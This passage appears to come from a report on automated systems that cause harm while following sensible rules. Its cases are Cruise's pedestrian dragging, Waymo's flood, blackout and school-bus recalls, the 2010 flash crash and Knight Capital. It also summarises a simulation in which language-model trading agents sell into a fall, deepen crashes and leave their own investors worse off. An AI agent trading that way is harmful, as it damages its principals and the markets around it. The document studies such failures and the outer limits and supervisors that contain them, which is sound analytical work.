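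The car recorded a side impact, for which its rule was to pull over into the outermost lane. If it had recorded a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a valid place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped after 20 feet because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

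Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door, because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road and may cause another crash. Koopman suspects that criticism of Cruise for stranded cars that blocked streets may have influenced the design. He doubts that any car should move by itself after hitting something that might be a person, and suggests that it wait briefly for remote assistance from staff who advise the car without steering it. Cruise's remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

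Unstable labels, which caused problems for Uber's car in Tempe, also occurred in Cruise's car, but they did not affect what it did after the impact. Cruise's software treated anything the car hit that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, which was a better design than Uber's. The car failed because it had the wrong position for the pedestrian. This was partly because the lidar had lost most of its view of her. But a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs but never labelled or tracked them.

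The dragging meets the three conditions better than the Tempe crash does. Cruise relied on its cars enough to run them with no one inside, and it described this as their first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and the car pulled over as the rule required. The rule did not account for the possibility that someone was under the car. If the software had kept the car stopped until a person had checked, the car would still have hit the woman but would not have dragged her.

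The main complication is that the map had a mislabelled lane edge, which is an ordinary mistake, and a correct label would have kept the car still. Koopman replies that maps will always contain errors and the design has to cope with them. Also, if the same thing had happened in an inner lane with a perfect map, the same rule would have made the car pull over with the woman underneath it.

Cruise's staff were less inclined to see an omission. Koopman reports that they described expecting the car to keep track of a pedestrian in a crash like this as an "insane hypothetical". California suspended the company's permits later that month, partly because officials said Cruise had not told them about the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

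### Waymo: standing water on fast roads

The software can also recognise a hazard and then respond to it badly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,791 cars because their software might slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the company filed the recall on 30 April 2026, after one of its cars entered a flooded road in San Antonio during severe weather. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the water carried the car off. The car was empty, and nobody was hurt.

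In its May letter acknowledging the recall, the US road safety regulator noted that the software had been able to recognise the hazard and slow the car, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). More sensitive detection of water might therefore not have helped. One likely difficulty is that most water on roads is shallow enough to drive through, but its depth is hard to judge from the surface. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin made the opposite mistake, blocking traffic at a patch of water that human drivers in the next lane were getting through, according to FOX 7 Austin.

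As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain by tightening the weather conditions in which they could operate and limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur during intense rain. It also updated their maps. All the affected cars had these changes by 20 April, before the formal recall, and the company also suspended its service in San Antonio. It was still developing a permanent fix in mid-May.

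Restricting where and under what conditions a car drives has the great advantage of working before the software can judge the depth of water. Uber did something similar after the Tempe crash, when it resumed testing on a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 mph. But avoiding floods this way relies on a forecast of where water will collect instead of a judgement about the water in front of the car, and a flash flood can occur on a road that nobody had marked as risky. Passengers also lose the service whenever the forecast is too cautious.

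The flood case is at most a mild example of the pattern. Waymo's cars were making more than half a million trips a week, and the company said their crash rates were better than those of human drivers. Losing a car in a flood was a bad outcome by Waymo's own standards, although much less serious than the injuries in Tempe and San Francisco. It is unclear whether the case meets the conditions, because the regulator's description is consistent with two causes. The software may have been following a rule to slow down and continue that did not allow for deep water, in which case it does. Or Waymo may have specified that the cars should stop, and a programming mistake let them go on, which would make it a malfunction.

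### Hazards without a fault

Traditional safety engineering for cars concentrates on failures such as a dead sensor or a computer that crashes, so it would have missed the dragging in San Francisco. The international standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken. These can arise from an incomplete specification, or from sensors and algorithms that are not good enough for the situation. Koopman cites the standard in response to Exponent's finding that the Cruise car had no relevant fault, which he takes as a reason to look for these insufficiencies as well as for defects.

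Under the standard, developers consider whether each situation is hazardous and whether they already know about it. They can deal with a known hazard by improving the system or by keeping the system out of that situation, as Waymo did with its weather limits. They use analysis and testing to look for unknown hazards so that they can deal with those too. The aim is to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, not to prove that none remains.

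One objection is that the list of situations never ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 kinds of trouble each occur once in 10 million miles on average, and 10,000 rarer kinds each occur once in a billion miles. After 50 million miles of testing, a developer can expect to have met all but about seven of the first 1,000, but only about 500 of the rarer kinds. One of the roughly 9,500 rarer kinds not yet met will still occur about once every 100,000 miles. The first 50 million miles of testing would remove roughly nine-tenths of the unfamiliar encounters, but another 50 million would remove only about a tenth of those that remain.

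Waymo's recalls may seem to support this objection. The company had recorded 170 million driverless miles by the time of the flood recall. In June it recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, and cars had entered closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed. A year earlier, the company had recalled more than 1,200 cars after minor crashes with obstacles in the road. Its cars have also had trouble with school buses.

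Roadworks, floods and school buses are not rare, and anyone asked to list what a car might meet would probably name all of them within an hour. The same is true of people crossing away from a crosswalk, a situation Uber was training its own operators for. The developers could easily have listed these situations, and the difficulty was making the car handle them well. Of the failures described here, only the pedestrian thrown from another car is a good example of something a careful team might not have thought of.

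A developer doesn't need to foresee each situation separately. After Tempe, Uber made two changes to how its software predicted people's movements. It added crossing the road away from a crosswalk to the goals a pedestrian might have, which covers one more situation. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. This would help with anything the software has trouble classifying, such as a person in a wheelchair or a runaway shopping trolley, even if nobody at Uber had thought of it. Koopman's proposal that a car should locate every nearby person before it moves after a crash is similarly general. It would have protected the woman in San Francisco even if nobody had imagined how she would get under the car.

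General rules of this kind cause problems too, because most of them make the car slow down, stop or wait. Uber suppressed braking because it feared its cars would stop too readily, and Cruise's cars pulled over partly to keep the lanes clear. Stopping can also be dangerous, particularly on a freeway or in rising water. Developers can assess some of these problems, but not all, by testing one car at a time. During widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars stopped in traffic that they caused gridlock.

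## Sensible rules that do harm when many systems act at once

The Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco were following a cautious rule. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and disabled hundreds of traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask for confirmation that it has made the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle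 of the street with hazard lights flashing.

Asking before crossing is sensible for one car, but that doesn't mean it is sensible for a whole fleet. Assuming that whatever is true of each part is true of the whole is called the *fallacy of composition*. For example, a driver who turns into a side street to avoid a jam saves time, but if everyone in the jam does the same, the side street jams too.

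In that example the harm adds up. Other cases also involve *positive feedback*, in which the effects of a change make the change bigger. ("Positive" describes the direction of the effect, not whether it is good.) Suppose each round of effects is g times the size of the one before. A change of 1 then grows to 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1. The original change doubles when g is 0.5 and grows to ten times its size when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the growth continues until something outside the loop stops it.

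Developers who test one system alone usually hold the rest of the world fixed. When they test a trading rule on last year's prices, those prices cannot change in response to the rule's orders. A single test car at a dark traffic light takes up hardly any of the remote staff's time. Repeating either test a thousand times would not show what happens when the market reacts or when hundreds of cars need help at once.

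### Why the cars had to wait

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten remote assistance staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day the fleet sends five a minute, and each car gets its answer in about half a minute. If a power cut raises the number to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a car joining the queue will stand in the road for ten minutes. The company could have tested the system at three times normal demand and found nothing wrong, because the staff can keep up with 15 requests a minute.

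The overload described so far is only a composition effect, in which requests for help add up to more than the staff can handle. There may also have been feedback, because a stopped car can trap the cars behind it, which may then need help too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent of the rest.

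Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals, and says its own delays contributed. The company has an interest in this explanation, but the city was clearly in trouble anyway, with police directing traffic by hand and residents advised to stay at home. Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

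The case fits the three conditions fairly well, although Waymo acknowledges only congestion as a harm. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. It had not accounted for how many cars might request checks at the same moment. Its main remedy is to send the cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark signals more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also gives staff fewer chances to catch a car's mistake.

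Waymo ran both the cars and the service that answered their requests, so it could in principle have estimated how many a large power cut would produce. A trading firm cannot make the equivalent estimate because it does not know the rules its competitors' programs follow.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the 2010 crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares. It drew partly on early work by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash* (2010), the final version of which appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017.

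The crash began in the *E-mini*, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. An investor who owns shares can guard against a fall by selling E-minis, because the profit on that sale roughly offsets the loss on the shares. To protect itself this way, Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas, wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. It used an execution algorithm that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

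The rule was reasonable. A statement quoted by Benefits Canada says that the algorithm was meant to limit the effect on the price, since traders generally see higher volume as a reasonable sign of better liquidity. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the order large but basically unremarkable, and says the company had been making similar trades for decades.

Traders were already nervous. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) mentions bad economic news from Europe and says that sellers were having trouble finding buyers by mid-afternoon. The table follows the regulators' account, with some details from Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title.

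| Time (New York) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | The fund's algorithm begins to sell |
| About 2:42 | A gradual fall in the E-mini's price turns into a steep one |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day; the exchange pauses trading in the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to rise |
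| 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, trade at one cent, having traded at $39.98 three minutes earlier |
| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the crash |

The E-mini lost 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and gained 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it. Some of the first buyers were investors who meant to keep the contracts. Others were *arbitrageurs*, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold shares, or funds that track the same index, and those sales spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

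Many of the contracts went to *high-frequency traders*, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions. They soon had as many contracts as they wanted and began to sell. According to the regulators' staff, these traders then bought and resold contracts among themselves. Each resale added to the trading volume, although no new investor had bought a contract to hold.

A market can have high trading volume but little liquidity. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. On the day of the crash, these accounts made up about 29% of the total volume of 5.1 million contracts, but their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts. Traders like these could not hold many of a seller's 75,000 contracts for more than a few seconds.

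### Four minutes of the selling rule

The fund's rule can be written as

Sₜ = 0.09 × Vₜ₋₁,

where Sₜ is the number of contracts the algorithm sells in minute t and Vₜ₋₁ is the total volume in the minute before. The formula has no term for the price, and it makes no distinction between volume from lasting buyers and volume from resales.

Suppose other people's ordinary trading comes to a constant 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the algorithm's own sale. The total volume is then Vₜ = 10,000 + m × Sₜ. The table shows the effect of resales by comparing a calm market, where m is 2, with a market where m is 15. All the numbers are invented.

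| Minute | Algorithm sells (m = 2) | Total volume (m = 2) | Algorithm sells (m = 15) | Total volume (m = 15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 900 | 11,800 | 900 | 23,500 |
| 2 | 1,062 | 12,124 | 2,115 | 41,725 |
| 3 | 1,091 | 12,182 | 3,755 | 66,329 |
| 4 | 1,096 | 12,193 | 5,970 | 99,544 |

Suppose buyers who plan to hold the contracts will take 1,500 a minute from the fund at the current price. In the calm market the algorithm never sells that many. In the other market it passes 1,500 in the second minute, and after that the price has to fall to attract more buyers. The algorithm still sells faster, because it responds only to volume.

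Combining the two formulas gives Vₜ = 10,000 + 0.09m × Vₜ₋₁, so the feedback factor g is 0.09m. This factor reaches 1 when each contract changes hands about 11 times. Below that, the volume settles at a steady level, about 12,200 in the calm case. The fund could therefore have used the rule for years without trouble, and its own past sales would have been poor evidence of what would happen on a day with many more resales.

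The real algorithm did speed up. At the average volume of the three previous days, about 5,900 contracts a minute, the rule would have sold about 530 a minute and needed well over two hours to finish. On 6 May it sold about 35,000 contracts in its first 13 and a half minutes, or 2,600 a minute, roughly five times as fast. These figures do not show how much of the acceleration was caused by the algorithm's own sales. Other frightened investors were also selling, and their trades would have increased the volume, and therefore the algorithm's sales, even if nobody had resold any of the fund's contracts.

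This is extremal Goodhart, because volume was a good proxy for liquidity only in the conditions that traders were used to.

### How a five-second pause may have stopped the fall

The exchange's software started the pause automatically. According to IFM, the Institute for Financial Markets, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange carried out no trades. The pause was meant to keep the falling price from triggering a cascade of *stop-loss orders*, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Such an order protects one investor from a long decline, but when thousands of investors have placed them at slightly different levels, each sale can push the price down to the next trigger.

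The pause probably did little to slow the fund's algorithm. By the formula, a five-second pause would have reduced the next minute's selling by about a twelfth. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that fundamental sellers, meaning accounts that sold much more than they bought over the day, kept selling heavily after trading resumed.

The pause more likely helped by giving buyers time. When hardly any buy orders are left, even a small sale moves the price a long way, and the price can drop again before anyone decides it is a bargain. During the pause, buy orders could build up without sellers immediately using them up. The next sale would then have moved the price less, giving other programs less reason to sell.

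Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the pause alone caused the recovery. They found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, started reaching the public data feed late at about the same time as the crash began, and that the delay grew. Once it reached 90 seconds, the late reports started to be labelled as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn when they could not tell which prices were current, and returned when the labels made this clear. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and accept that the pause may also have been necessary. The pause and the labelling came too close together for their timing alone to show whether one or both caused the recovery.

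A pause in one market also does not protect the markets connected to it. More than three minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover, Accenture's shares traded at a cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders, including stop-loss orders. An order to sell a share once it falls below $35 is meant to limit the owner's loss, but it sets no minimum price, so the share can be sold for a cent even if the owner would rather keep it.

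### Who or what caused the crash?

One large sale probably did not push the price down by itself. The algorithm was set to account for only 9% of the trading. It still had 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts to sell when the price began to recover, and the price kept rising while heavy selling continued. These facts are easier to explain if the damage done by each sale depended on how other traders were behaving at the time. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

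Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, the most common suspects, did not cause the crash but made it worse. In normal conditions, these traders tend to trade in the direction the price is moving. On the three days before the crash, they bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible step, than when it did not move. Slower market makers tended to trade against the price. High-frequency traders were also much more likely than market makers to take the last contracts on offer just before the price moved. In a calm market, this speeds up small price changes by a few milliseconds, but when everyone is selling, it can help use up the remaining buy orders.

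The high-frequency traders hardly changed their behaviour during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues modelled how these accounts' holdings responded to earlier holdings and price changes, and tested whether the relationship was different while prices were falling. All but one of the differences were statistically insignificant. They write that someone looking only at a graph of these traders' holdings could not tell which of the four days was the day of the crash. This counts against the idea that the programs had malfunctioned. Other researchers cannot easily check the result, because the records are confidential and the CFTC later closed academic access to them.

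Another explanation is that the links between markets broke down. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than a fund tracking the same index, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell the tracking fund, so somebody selling E-minis also benefits from buyers in the stock market. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, present what they call suggestive evidence that this activity broke down. The fund selling E-minis would then have had to rely on buyers in the E-mini market, which they show can be extremely costly for a large seller. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, one of the two recommends watching for early signs of such a breakdown, comparing them to the weaker waves that arrive before an earthquake's destructive ones.

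Aldrich and colleagues object that an earlier version of that study used snapshots of order data taken 25 milliseconds apart, which they consider too coarse to work out causes in so fast a market. Even so, a breakdown of arbitrage would be consistent with the regulators' account and would help explain why so few buyers were left when the algorithm was selling fastest.

Part of the crash may have been due to misuse. In 2015, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to it by *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing large orders that one intends to cancel. Sarao's sell orders were well above the current price, so nobody was likely to accept them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish that he had caused the crash.

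Aldrich and colleagues tested the government's claim using every order in the market, timed to the millisecond, instead of only completed trades. Sell orders far from the current price did pile up in the hour before the crash, which is consistent with spoofing. But across several days of data, they found little or no relationship between such imbalances and later prices. They think it very unlikely that his orders caused the crash, and conclude that the fund's sale and the state of the market are enough to explain it. They cannot rule out that some programs were reacting to those distant orders, since nobody outside the trading firms knows what the programs were designed to do.

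The regulators' explanation has held up best, provided we read it as saying that several causes combined to produce the crash. On that reading, the crash meets the three conditions. The algorithm followed its rule, the fund sold at prices it would have wanted to avoid, and the rule ignored both the price and whether buyers kept what they bought or resold it. In the 2012 losses of the trading firm Knight Capital, by contrast, the software did something that nobody had intended. The evidence for the third condition is still weaker than it was for the hospital software that predicted costs, because Obermeyer and colleagues could retrain that model and compare the results, while nobody can rerun 6 May 2010 with a price limit in the algorithm.

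### Language-model agents that sell into a fall

In the preprint *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a market in which some traders are *language-model agents*, programs that use a language model to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. The underlying models are general-purpose, but each agent only manages one investor's shares.

The first step was to measure how gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash trade. Each model received descriptions of a stock's recent prices and of a position of 300 shares, which the investor either had just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. Without any news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek tended to sell after a large fall if the position was already losing money, and did so 89% of the time after a 6% fall. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold.

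An investor might reasonably want an agent that sells a losing position when the market falls. To see what happens when hundreds of investors have the same agent, Wang and Saxena placed up to 800 agents in a market for a single stock whose true value stays at $100 a share. Each agent makes a decision every four minutes and, when it sells, sells its whole position in one order. The price moves in proportion to the difference between shares bought and sold, plus random noise. When prices have been volatile, each sale can move the price up to five times as much. "Value traders" buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100.

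A seller can therefore push the price down only until the value traders are buying as fast as he is selling. If he sells at a steady q shares a second, the price stops falling q/80 dollars below $100. Wang and Saxena imitated the 2010 crash with a program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The formula gives a fall of about $9.17, or 9.2%, and the price in the simulation also fell by 9.2%.

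With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the same program caused a fall of 17.3% when the agents decided every four minutes and 35.9% when they decided every minute. The agents held 120,000 shares between them. If they sold them all within four minutes, they would add 500 shares a second, enough to lower the price by another $6.25. If they sold within one minute, they could add 2,000 shares a second and lower the price by another $25. These rough calculations suggest total falls of about 15% and 34%, slightly less than the simulated falls. Faster agents made the crash deeper because buyers had less time to absorb the same number of shares.

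This result requires no attacker or faulty agent. In the 17.3% crash, the agents sold about two-thirds of their shares at prices at least 5% below the true value, leaving their own investors 6.9% worse off than if they had held on. The agents could also turn a smaller disturbance into a crash. In 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, a sale that would by itself have lowered the price by 2.6% led to a fall of at least 5%.

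The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions, as these results for the imitation of 2010 show.

| Setting | Fall without agents | Fall with 400 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek agents, deciding every four minutes | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Deciding every minute | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Each agent on its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| The three models mixed equally | 9.2% | 12.8% |
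| Five types of investor, such as savers and day traders | 9.2% | 14.1% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Hard limits outside the model | 9.2% | 9.2% |

Variety among the agents reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. Gemini agents on their own deepened the crash only to 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect. But 400 Luna agents deepened the crash to 12.7% when Wang and Saxena gave some of them the personality of a *momentum trader*, who sells when prices fall.

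Luna also shows that a crash can happen without feedback. In another experiment, the agents received a fake headline saying that regulators were investigating the company. They did not react to one another's effect on the price, but most of them sold because of the headline. Within a few minutes, the combined response of 400 agents lowered the price by 9.6%. Without agents, the headline lowered it by 0.1%.

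Several assumptions may exaggerate the danger. All the agents hold the same thinly traded share, and selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. Real agents might also split up their orders. When each DeepSeek agent split its sale into four, the crash deepened only to 11.2%. Other assumptions probably understate the danger. The value traders never run out of money or get too scared to buy, whereas in 2010 almost all the buy orders disappeared.

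It is also uncertain how many real agents work like this. Wang and Saxena based their agents on 15 academic designs, and none of the seven with published code can place an order without further work. But Robinhood, an American broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. Wang and Saxena also cite a warning by the Bank of England in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. Their simulation shows one way this could happen, but not how likely it is.

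### Halting agents and markets

The hard limits in the table stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position, whatever the model recommends. They also cap its holding at the 300 shares it started with. An agent that reaches the loss limit keeps its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced that limit with a stop-loss order that sold the shares at the same 3%, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price falling by more than half, because each group's sales triggered the next group's. For a single investor, the two rules might seem about equally cautious.

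A halt for the whole market was less effective than the limits on each agent. Wang and Saxena tested a version of Limit Up-Limit Down, a rule US exchanges now have. In their version, the price must stay within 5% of its average over the last five minutes, and if it stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Trading stopped twice per run in the simulated crash, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%, probably partly because their orders waited during the pause and went ahead afterwards. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend following a short pause with a coordinated reopening through an auction, so that buyers and sellers return at the same time.

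Wang and Saxena also tested a rule that freezes all the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. It, too, brought the simulated crash back to 9.2%. But the rule can stop the agents unnecessarily on ordinary days, because their own trades can set it off. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A higher threshold reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5.

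## Limits, alarms and human supervisors that should stop a failure

The hard limits in Wang and Saxena's simulation worked because they did not depend on how the language model interpreted the market. They are a form of *outer limit*, a check outside a system that stops it regardless of what it calculates. Other examples are a cap on how much a firm can own and a rule that keeps driverless cars off certain roads. An *alarm* only alerts a person that something may be wrong, and that person has to stop the system. Owners can also rely on human supervisors, who watch the system or answer its queries.

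Limits, alarms and human supervisors do little good if they fail whenever the system does. In an invented example, a delivery robot makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000, and a check misses one mistake in 100. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, a mistake gets through on one trip in 100,000. But suppose half the robot's mistakes come from errors in its map, and the check uses the same map and misses all of those. The check then misses 50.5% of mistakes, and one gets through about every 2,000 trips. Making the check ten times better at catching the other half would only reduce the 50.5% to 50.05%. Giving the check a map from a different source would help far more.

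A good check can be much simpler than the system it checks. For example, a trading firm can enforce a position limit by counting the shares it holds, without knowing why its software bought them.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a limit

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The most complete description of its failure on 1 August 2012 is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order the firm accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

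The failure began in Knight's router, a program that received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until each customer's order was filled. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter that tracked the shares traded and stopped the smaller orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on again.

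In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on old code called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg from all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one, and the firm did not require anyone to check the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

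Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Its trades also moved market prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%.

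An internal system at Knight began emailing staff about the fault at about 8:01 a.m. and had sent 97 emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Hospital staff may ignore sepsis alarms because so many are false, but these emails were accurate and named the faulty function. Staff generally did not read them when they arrived because Knight had not designed them as alerts or made anyone responsible for reading them.

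After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to an order. Their monitoring tool showed positions but not the limits on them, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these were coming from. Technology staff searched for the cause while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Suspecting the newest code was reasonable, but they were experimenting on a system that was still connected to the market, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

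### What a position limit would have saved

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account, but had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. The table roughly estimates how much money such a link could have saved, assuming that the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions built up at a steady rate and that each dollar of them cost Knight 6.9 cents.

| Time until the router stops | Unwanted positions | Loss |
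| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| 20 seconds | $50 million | $3.5 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

An automatic limit of $50 million, 25 times the limit Knight chose, would have prevented over 99% of the loss. An alarm would have prevented less of it, even with someone watching the screen. If that person had taken five minutes to understand the problem and disconnect the router, Knight would still have lost about $51 million. The loss in both cases would probably have been somewhat higher than these estimates, because orders already at the exchanges could still have gone through after the router stopped.

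US rules already required a control of this kind. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that prevent erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC (2013) described the Knight case as its first enforcement action under the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

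Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. But the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

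Knight's router does not meet the first of the three conditions, because it did not do what Knight had specified. The case is mainly a malfunction, caused by an untested change and an incomplete installation. It belongs here because a missing limit allowed a technician's mistake to cause a loss of $460 million. Knight's controls fit the pattern better than its router does, because they passed the firm's own review, which left out the component that failed.

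A position limit also works without anyone diagnosing the failure. It would stop both a broken program and a correctly built one that was trading in conditions its rule had left out. But a limit of this kind can only catch a failure that pushes a measurable quantity far outside its normal range. The hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness would never have triggered one, since it could fill the usual number of places with the wrong patients. Limits on speed or location could also miss a car that passes a stopped school bus, because it may be driving at an ordinary speed on an ordinary street.

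### The school buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Waymo's cars were built to do this and also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These two functions conflicted after a software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the release had changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

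Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour. Between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way. It filed the recall on 10 December and said no collisions had occurred. Austin's school district had reported 19 incidents since the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In one, the district said, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

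These failures come fairly close to meeting the three conditions. Each rule was sensible by itself, Waymo acknowledged that the result was unacceptable, and the rule about blocking other vehicles did not account for a bus that needs the traffic around it to stay still. The first condition is doubtful, though. The rule had caused no known trouble before the September release, so the new prediction method may simply have been bad at telling when a car was in the way.

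Two months after the update, a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin for a different reason. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped to pick up students on an undivided street, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

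The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle went past in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including the Waymo car, and none hit anyone.

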